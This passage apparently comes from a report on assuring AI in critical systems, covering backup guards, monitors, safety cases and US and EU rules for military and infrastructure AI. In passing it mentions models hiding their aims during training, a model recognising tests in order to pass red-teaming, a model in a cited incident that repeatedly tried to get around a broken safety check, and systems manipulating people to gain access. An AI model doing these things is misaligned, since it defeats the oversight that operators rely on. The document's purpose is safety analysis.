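A shared cause nearly led to disaster in February 2005 on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes how two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks and used whichever one seemed healthier. The chosen computer sent the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. The pumping and the warning therefore both failed because the aircraft treated a fuel computer as healthy even when its commands weren't reaching the pumps.

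Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to AI safety methods. If ten methods each fail with probability 0.1 and disaster requires all ten to fail, its chance is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods that developers can easily add to current training shared almost all their weaknesses. The three are rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that another AI rates highly, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail, for instance, if a model hides its real aims during training or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

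They suggest combining methods with different weaknesses, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge and directly altering the internal activity linked to bad behaviour. But they reached these conclusions by argument, without measuring how often the methods fail together, and describe the analysis as highly exploratory. A physical guard such as the drone's has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

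### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two small probabilities without assuming the two parts of a system fail independently. The idea came from Sizewell B, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and the backup is hard-wired and needs no software. The backup was simple enough that it might be free of faults, which nobody could plausibly claim of the main system.

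They call such a backup "possibly perfect". A perfect backup never suffers a critical failure, however long it operates. Zhao (2016) adds in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* that perfection applies to a particular operating environment and can never be certain. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails when someone needs it, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect.

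1. If the backup is perfect, the whole system can't fail.
2. If the backup is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main system does.
3. The backup either has a fault or doesn't, whatever happens on a particular occasion. Knowing that it has one therefore reveals nothing about whether the main system will fail this time.

It follows that

probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B.

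The third step wouldn't work with two ordinary failure probabilities, because different programs tend to fail on the same hard cases.

Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* extends the result to systems that run continuously, replacing p_A with an hourly failure rate. This lets engineers combine testing and proof in one claim. About 4,600 hours (just over six months) of realistic testing without a failure give 99% confidence that the main system fails less than once in 1,000 hours. If mathematical analysis and testing of the simple channel put its chance of imperfection at one in 10,000, the combined failure rate is about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing this with the same confidence by testing alone would take about 46 million hours.

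Burns and Littlewood consider a rate below 10⁻⁷ quite reasonable for a real system. However, they analysed only missed deadlines, and it's much easier to check whether a program finished on time than whether it gave the right command.

The final claim must also account for the doubts about each part. Littlewood and Rushby report a simple rule, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

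A perfect guard is especially valuable for a system that makes many decisions. With no guard, the imaginary grid controller needed a failure probability of a few in a trillion per decision. A perfect guard never lets a harmful command through, so if a guard has a 99.9% chance of being perfect, the chance of any failure in ten years is at most 0.1%, whether the controller makes a thousand decisions or a trillion. If the guard is imperfect, it might let the controller's daily harmful command through every time, but the operator would soon find out.

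This calculation leaves out causes that could defeat both parts, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for them:

probability of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. With p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improve both parts to 10⁻⁴, the product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound falls only to about 10⁻⁵. For the grid operator, a 2% doubt that the guard's rules cover every way of causing a blackout would matter far more than the 0.1% doubt about its software.

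Even a widely used proof can contain a mistake. In 1994, researchers published a proof about message timing on the CAN bus, a communication link between a vehicle's components. Engineers had used the analysis to verify systems in at least 20 million cars before others found a flaw in 2007. Burns and Littlewood say the flaw would not have caused missed deadlines, but the case is a good reason not to set p_B at zero.

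In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" backup, which may fail, but only extremely rarely. Adding that failure probability to the product still gives a safe bound for a single use, but the bound for ten years again depends on the number of decisions.

### Guards around AI

Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers should protect AI systems this way because the usual grounds for trusting critical software don't apply to AI. Testing alone isn't enough, so engineers normally also rely on a detailed understanding of how a component works, which nobody has for a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with conventional components that engineers can analyse fully. They regard guaranteed safe AI, with its much broader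 proofs, as speculative.

Aircraft guidelines already allow a version of this. A function that needs the strictest level of software assurance can use a main system developed two levels lower, as long as the monitor for that system meets the strictest level.

The main obstacle is perception. A drone's guard needs only the drone's position, but a self-driving car's guard also needs the positions of pedestrians. If it relies on the AI's list of nearby objects, it can't react to anyone the AI has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified guard might have failed if it used the same information.

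A simple radar with emergency braking can brake for an object without identifying it. But it acts late and abruptly, and braking for whatever is ahead does little to protect against a car approaching from the side. Engineers therefore have to choose between crude safeguards they can verify and more capable ones that depend on AI themselves.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor of an AI's output. In a driving simulator, a neural network had to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres, with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. They turned this rule into a small monitoring program and ran 100 normal scenarios and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenarios without signalling a problem. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in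 the normal scenarios.

These are small samples for a safety claim. Two misses in 31 are consistent with a true miss rate from about 1% to 21%, and the rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6% per run. In both misses, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But the monitor would need its own reliable way to recognise pedestrians to enforce that rule on the road, and that is the problem the network was there to solve.

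The air-defence network has the same difficulty, since no instrument measures whether an aircraft is hostile. A rule against firing at anything that broadcasts a civilian identification signal would be easy to verify, but an enemy bomber could broadcast that signal too.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several layers, as nuclear power stations do. The ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range without shutting it down, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if the other two fail. The limitation system doesn't need as strong a proof as the shutdown system, because its main purpose is to make disruptive shutdowns rare. A self-driving car could similarly have a second AI system focused on safety, with simple emergency braking as the last layer.

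Engineers can also make the task easier to safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it no longer needs to recognise other traffic. A grid company could let its AI adjust the output of power stations but give it no control over the switches on the main lines. This would remove many of the ways the AI could cause an emergency, though it would also make the AI somewhat less useful during one.

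### When stopping is dangerous

Littlewood and Rushby say that pairing a main system with a backup is most suitable when the system has a safe state. A train can stop, and a reactor can usually shut down, although Bloomfield and Rushby note that a complete shutdown can be complicated and may need expert operators. Air defence has no safe state, because both firing and holding fire can kill people, as the two Patriot cases showed.

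Yang and Wang say a system can respond to a dangerous output by stopping safely, switching to a simpler backup that keeps it working, or continuing with reduced performance. An air-defence battery might return the decision to its crew, which would be sensible if an aircraft was ten minutes away but perhaps useless if a missile was 20 seconds away.

A grid controller's backup also has to act, because leaving every switch where it is may let a blackout spread when lines are overloading one after another. A simple backup could disconnect some customers in a fixed order to save the rest of the grid, but this may not work for every combination of faults. Suppose the controller issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, the monitor catches every one, and the backup fails to save the grid in one takeover out of 100. The failure rate is then 10⁻⁵ per hour, and improving the monitor can't lower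 it.

In a severe emergency, the backup may be unable to return the system to safety. The drone's proof assumed that the drone started far enough from the boundary for the backup to stop it. If a storm destroys three major lines at once, the grid may already be past the point where its backup could save it. The monitor would then reject every command, including the one most likely to limit the damage. Engineers can give the monitor a second set of rules for such emergencies, such as protecting hospitals first, but those rules would not guarantee that the grid survives.

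A guard can also make an emergency worse by acting when it shouldn't. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a rule that was reasonable in normal flight and wrong in the kind of emergency where the pilots most needed their instruments.

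### Sequences of permitted commands

A guard that checks one command at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a city has a battery that stores 400 megawatt-hours and needs 200 of them for the evening peak. From noon, the controller sells 100 megawatt-hours every hour. Each sale keeps every line and voltage within its limits, so a monitor that checks only those limits approves every sale. By four o'clock the battery is empty, and the city faces a blackout that evening.

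A better monitor would check whether each sale would leave the city enough energy for the evening. It would reject the third sale, which would leave only 100 megawatt-hours. But this monitor needs a forecast of demand, which makes it less simple, and a wrong forecast could make it fail. Checking the resulting state can prevent a harmful sequence only if the state includes whatever is building up. The model's workarounds in the incident Peiris describes didn't move any physical quantity steadily towards a limit.

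*Safe-SDL* includes rules about the order of operations and also deals with delays between a command and its execution. A laboratory robot's path may be clear when the monitor approves a movement and blocked a few seconds later. Under its procedure, the system reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the result against the safety limits, carries out the operation under observation and confirms the final state. If any step fails, the system abandons the operation. This seems practical for a chemistry experiment, but a grid controller may have only a fraction of a second to respond to a fault.

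### The price of caution

Every safety margin reduces performance. The drone can't fly at full speed within 63 metres of its boundary, even when a better pilot could do so safely. The controller also has to plan its actions to avoid triggering its guard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a self-driving car may have to avoid a safe, efficient manoeuvre because it would probably trigger the emergency brakes.

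False alarms can do much more harm. Suppose the grid monitor wrongly rejects one safe command in 100,000. With a million commands a day, the backup would take control unnecessarily ten times a day, compared with once a day for a harmful command. If each unnecessary takeover had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a blackout, the guard itself would cause one about every three years.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate the total risk by adding the two kinds of failure, each weighted by the harm it causes. Modest assurance against false alarms is enough when a false alarm only makes a pilot read a checklist, but if it can blank the pilots' displays or disconnect a city, the guard has to avoid false alarms almost as reliably as it stops an unsafe controller.

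Designers can reduce false alarms by making the guard less sensitive, but it may then miss real dangers. Littlewood and Rushby suspect this is why the A340's warning computer ignored the low-fuel alarm. They think a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

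## What evidence do infrastructure and military rules accept?

Current rules for AI in critical systems mostly require tests, documents and human oversight. They usually let developers or officials decide how often a system may fail. The European Union's AI Act sets no maximum failure rate for AI that protects a power grid, and neither does US policy on autonomous weapons. Older industries combine tests, estimates and proofs in a safety case. AI developers now use the same term, but some safety engineers think the developers have lowered the standard for what counts as one.

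### Rules for civil infrastructure

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer of such a system must manage foreseeable risks, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The developer must also test it against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but can choose those thresholds itself, and generally assesses its own compliance without an outside body. In 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2027. They don't apply to purely military systems.

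The Act's original preamble describes a safety component as something that protects infrastructure but isn't necessary for it to function, such as a water pressure monitor. On that reading, an AI guard that checks the imaginary grid controller's commands would be a safety component, but the controller itself might not be, because the grid needs it to run.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function on a particular aircraft. A developer therefore couldn't get a general-purpose AI model approved for flight. An aircraft maker would have to show that the model was safe in one job on one type of aircraft.

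Nuclear engineers define the worst events a plant must survive, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might hit the reactor building. Security planners do the same for attackers. A grid operator could use this method for storms and intruders, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be hard to list enough events to cover an AI system's possible uses.

They consider the level of tolerable risk a social and political question, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. The public may also hold machines to a stricter standard than people. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver. If people felt the same about electricity, a controller that caused half as many blackouts as human staff might still be unacceptable.

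### US military rules

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in 2023. Its central requirement, quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every shot. The directive also calls for rigorous verification and realistic testing, and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

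In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until early September, to complete it and requires a review every year. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI.

The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. This usefully separates failures in expected conditions from failures after a distributional shift. But the memorandum sets no numerical threshold for either, so an official could call a system reliable after a hundred tests or a billion.

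The memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum expresses only nominal support for civil liberties.

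Human oversight may also be shrinking. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new version of the US military's targeting doctrine, which officials approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating each action, and envisages AI systems that initiate actions while humans monitor them. It also says future wars may require complete autonomy. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own, and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

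Monitoring helps only if the person has time to notice a mistake and stop it. If a human spent ten seconds checking each of the grid controller's million daily decisions, the company would need about 116 people on duty at all times. In air defence, a ten-second check may take too long to stop a mistake.

The department is stricter about software that AI writes. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Reviewing code is much easier than reviewing an AI controller's commands, because developers can hold the code until someone has checked it.

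On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The project will try a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders issued further guidance by early December. A Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over its own operational tests. That might speed up testing, but the people under pressure to field a weapon would also judge whether it was ready.

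### Claim, argument and evidence

A traditional safety case consists of a claim about how safe one system is in a stated use and environment, evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the grid company claims that its AI controller has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a regional blackout in any year. A simple guard checks every command, and a backup takes over whenever the grid leaves the conditions that the guard's proof covers. The safety case might list the following ways the controller could cause a blackout. The numbers are illustrative.

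| Cause of a blackout | Evidence | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| The guard has a fault and allows a harmful command | A machine-checked proof and a review of its assumptions put the chance of a fault at 0.02% | 0.02% |
| The grid leaves the proven conditions and the backup fails | Weather records and simulations put the first event at 2% a year, and 300 successful drills put the second below 1% | 0.02% |
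| Something that nobody listed defeats both safeguards | Expert judgement after a long red-teaming exercise | 0.05% |
| **Total** | | **0.09%** |

The argument is that the table covers every possible cause, so the total risk is at most the sum of the rows. The first row uses the cautious assumption that a faulty guard would lead to a blackout within the year. None of the rows depends on the AI controller behaving well, because the company has no strong evidence that it will. More than half of the total comes from the third row, which has the weakest evidence.

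Bloomfield and Rushby say that a safety case should state how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. The table depends on four estimates: the chance of a fault in the guard, the chance of leaving the proven conditions, the chance that the backup fails, and the chance of an unlisted cause. If assessors were 95% confident in each estimate, their doubts would add up to at most 20%, so they could be at least 80% confident in the total. A regulator might reasonably want more confidence than that before trusting the controller with a city's electricity.

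### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

People who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this confirmation bias, along with complacency, the main hazard in assurance. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires reviewers to record specific doubts, called defeaters. A finished case must refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

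For example, a reviewer might object that the company ran its 300 drills in calm weather, even though storms are the usual reason the grid leaves the proven conditions. If the backup fails 10% of the time in a storm, the second row rises from 0.02% to 0.2%. The total becomes 0.27%, so the claim fails. The company would have to improve the backup or make a weaker claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step from a measured claim to a useful one to rest on an explicit theory, ideally one that assessors have already approved. For example, engineers who have measured that a backup worked in 300 drills need such a theory to conclude that it will work in an emergency. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation lacks these theories. A developer can report that a model passed a million tests, but there is no accepted way to infer from that result how the model will behave in a war.

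They also ask how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind, and whether it would support the opposite claim almost as well. Suppose a safe model passes a red-teaming exercise 99% of the time, and a dangerous model passes 95% of the time because it recognises tests. Someone who thought the two equally likely should respond to a pass by raising their estimate that the model is safe from 50% to only about 51%.

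Under Assurance 2.0, assessors can accept a claim only if they cannot think of any new information that would change their judgement. A simple guard might meet that standard, but a large neural network seems unlikely to, because one new jailbreak could change the assessors' minds.

### How AI assurance can go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI assurance might address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the right ones, or fail to explain its conclusions to the people affected.

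Bloomfield and Rushby's first concern is mainly that the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul focus too narrowly on malicious people using hypothetical future systems to threaten humanity. An advanced model can also do harm through an ordinary mistake in a narrow job, and a minor fault can become intolerable when millions of copies repeat it. Assessors may also define the system too narrowly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when a faulty update disabled computers around the world. A grid company that assessed only its AI model could miss the same danger in how it sends updates to its substations.

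They say red-teaming, random testing and robustness checks deliver "very low confidence". They think engineers can't reach the reliability that a critical system needs by trying harder with everyday methods. Apart from the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, none of the company or government frameworks they examined mentioned guards or layered defences. The others relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model when it misbehaved, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. Developers have greatly expanded their testing since then, but more tests don't provide the missing theories.

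Bloomfield and Rushby consider even guaranteed safe AI incomplete. They divide the development of a critical system into eight steps, and the world model, specification and verifier of guaranteed safe AI correspond to only three of them. The approach doesn't explicitly include the three steps they consider most important and most likely to go wrong, which are searching for hazards, checking that the safety requirements cover them, and making the overall safety case. They give the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of these steps going wrong.

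The third danger arises partly because safety cases can be very long. Bloomfield and Rushby want users to get a short statement of why a system is safe and under what conditions. The operator in the grid example would need to know that the proof does not apply in certain storms. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe, so that people can compare the two arguments.

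### The dispute over standards

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have adopted the language of safety engineering but not its requirements, and that this makes it easier to sell unsafe systems to the military. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the technology industry.

In traditional practice, society first decides how much risk to accept, and a safety case then shows that a system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the limit itself. If the developer chooses both the limit and the evidence, meeting the limit means much less. Khlaaf and West also criticise developers for claiming that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or an acceptable probability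 of one.

"Red-teaming" has also changed its meaning. In computer security, it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an intruder. In AI, it usually means trying to get harmful outputs from a model. Khlaaf and West think this is a poor substitute for testing a particular system at the edges of its intended use, against hazards engineers have identified beforehand. A military buyer who knows the older meanings may think a system has passed stricter tests than it has.

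Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk but shouldn't decide whether the public has to accept it. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of one per 100 million. Khlaaf and West want public bodies to set comparable limits for AI. They warn that a low standard in defence could spread to civilian infrastructure, because the two often share safety standards.

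Their examples include an algorithm the Israeli military used in Gaza to estimate how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data. It didn't allow for phones that were turned off or children without phones. An error in this estimate can affect the later steps of an attack. If an operation has five AI-assisted steps and each is right 95% of the time, all five will be right only about 77% of the time, assuming independent errors. Testing each step separately would make the whole operation look more reliable than it is.

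Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard for AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a fair objection to comparing simple error rates, but a commander still has to compare the harm an AI system would do with the harm a human crew would do.

The criticism of vague safety claims is convincing, but it doesn't apply equally to all work on AI safety cases. Buhl and colleagues' sketch covers one AI agent in one isolated datacentre, and they admit that part of its argument fails in high-stakes use. Their approach is close to the traditional method, although the developer would still have to decide how many errors to tolerate. Khlaaf and West don't propose a numerical limit for military AI themselves, and they acknowledge that agreeing on one could take years or decades.

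Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model how their systems could cause harm and estimate the probabilities, that independent experts audit the results, and that regulators compare them with limits set in advance. These estimates would feed into a safety case. A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities would be only one input, because it doesn't show how likely the harm is or how bad it would be.

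### The case for faster approval

Waiting for better evidence can also kill people. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons and other equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside that of using the equipment. Officials can give temporary or conditional approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which may make approval the easier choice.

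Suppose drones attack a base ten times a year, and each one that gets through kills two people. The existing defences stop half of them, and a new AI system would stop nine out of ten. Delaying the new system by a year would lead to about eight more deaths. How much testing is worth waiting for depends on how much harm the system's mistakes could do.

| Deaths per serious mistake | Rate at which mistakes cancel the benefit | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
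|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight a year | 4.5 months with one unit, or two weeks with ten |
| 200 (an airliner) | One in 25 years | 75 years with one unit, or 7.5 years with ten |

Temporary approval after a short test could be sensible in the first case. In the second, the same test would provide almost no evidence about the most important danger, and the commander would need a safeguard that kept the weapon from firing at airliners.

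The memorandum also prevents the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. It doesn't permit compromises to public or service members' safety, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The rule against repeat reviews avoids wasted work if the conditions are also similar. But an identical weapon could meet very different inputs at a base near a busy airport, or after an enemy changed tactics. Officials would need to treat such a distributional shift as a material change, even if nobody had altered the equipment.

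Approval can be faster without relying on weaker evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to update safety cases more often. They say a US defence research programme showed that more of this work could be automated, although some of the tools are still immature. They also recommend asking how much harm a bad approval could do before anyone noticed, and whether that harm would be reversible.

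### Limiting what the system can do

Even without adequate assurance, an operator can reduce the damage a failure could cause. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, recommend controlling the circumstances in which people use an AI system, because researchers don't agree on which abilities would let it escape human control or how strong those abilities would have to be.

The starting point is the deployment context, meaning where an AI system works and what it does there. The same model is much less dangerous when it transcribes old military records than when it is part of a targeting system. Critical infrastructure and military operations can both be high-stakes environments. Some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be ruled out whatever the benefits or safeguards.

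An operator then limits the system's affordances (the things it can use to affect the world) and its permissions (what it may do with them). A model might have access to a social media site with permission to read posts but not publish them. The grid controller's limits could look like this.

| Affordance | Needed for balancing supply and demand? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Yes | Read only |
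| Power station output | Yes | Small changes within fixed limits |
| Switches on the main lines | No | No connection |
| Internet access | No | No connection |

These limits support a stronger kind of argument than a low failure rate does. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Similarly, a controller with no connection to the main switches can't open them directly, however badly it behaves. The company would still have to check for indirect routes, such as persuading an engineer to open a switch.

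Permissions that are only written instructions are much weaker, since the model in the incident Peiris describes kept trying to get around a broken safety check. Stix and colleagues also warn that advanced systems may manipulate people into giving them more access, and recommend reviewing the limits at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes.

The main drawback of these limits is that they make the AI less useful. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access as they improve. The grid company could probably accept its limits, because people or conventional software can operate the main switches. The air-defence network is harder to restrict, because its purpose is to fire missiles. Its commanders could let it fire on its own only at incoming missiles inside a closed military area, and require a human decision before it fires at any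 aircraft. That would protect airliners from a mistaken label only if the network could reliably tell a missile from an aircraft.
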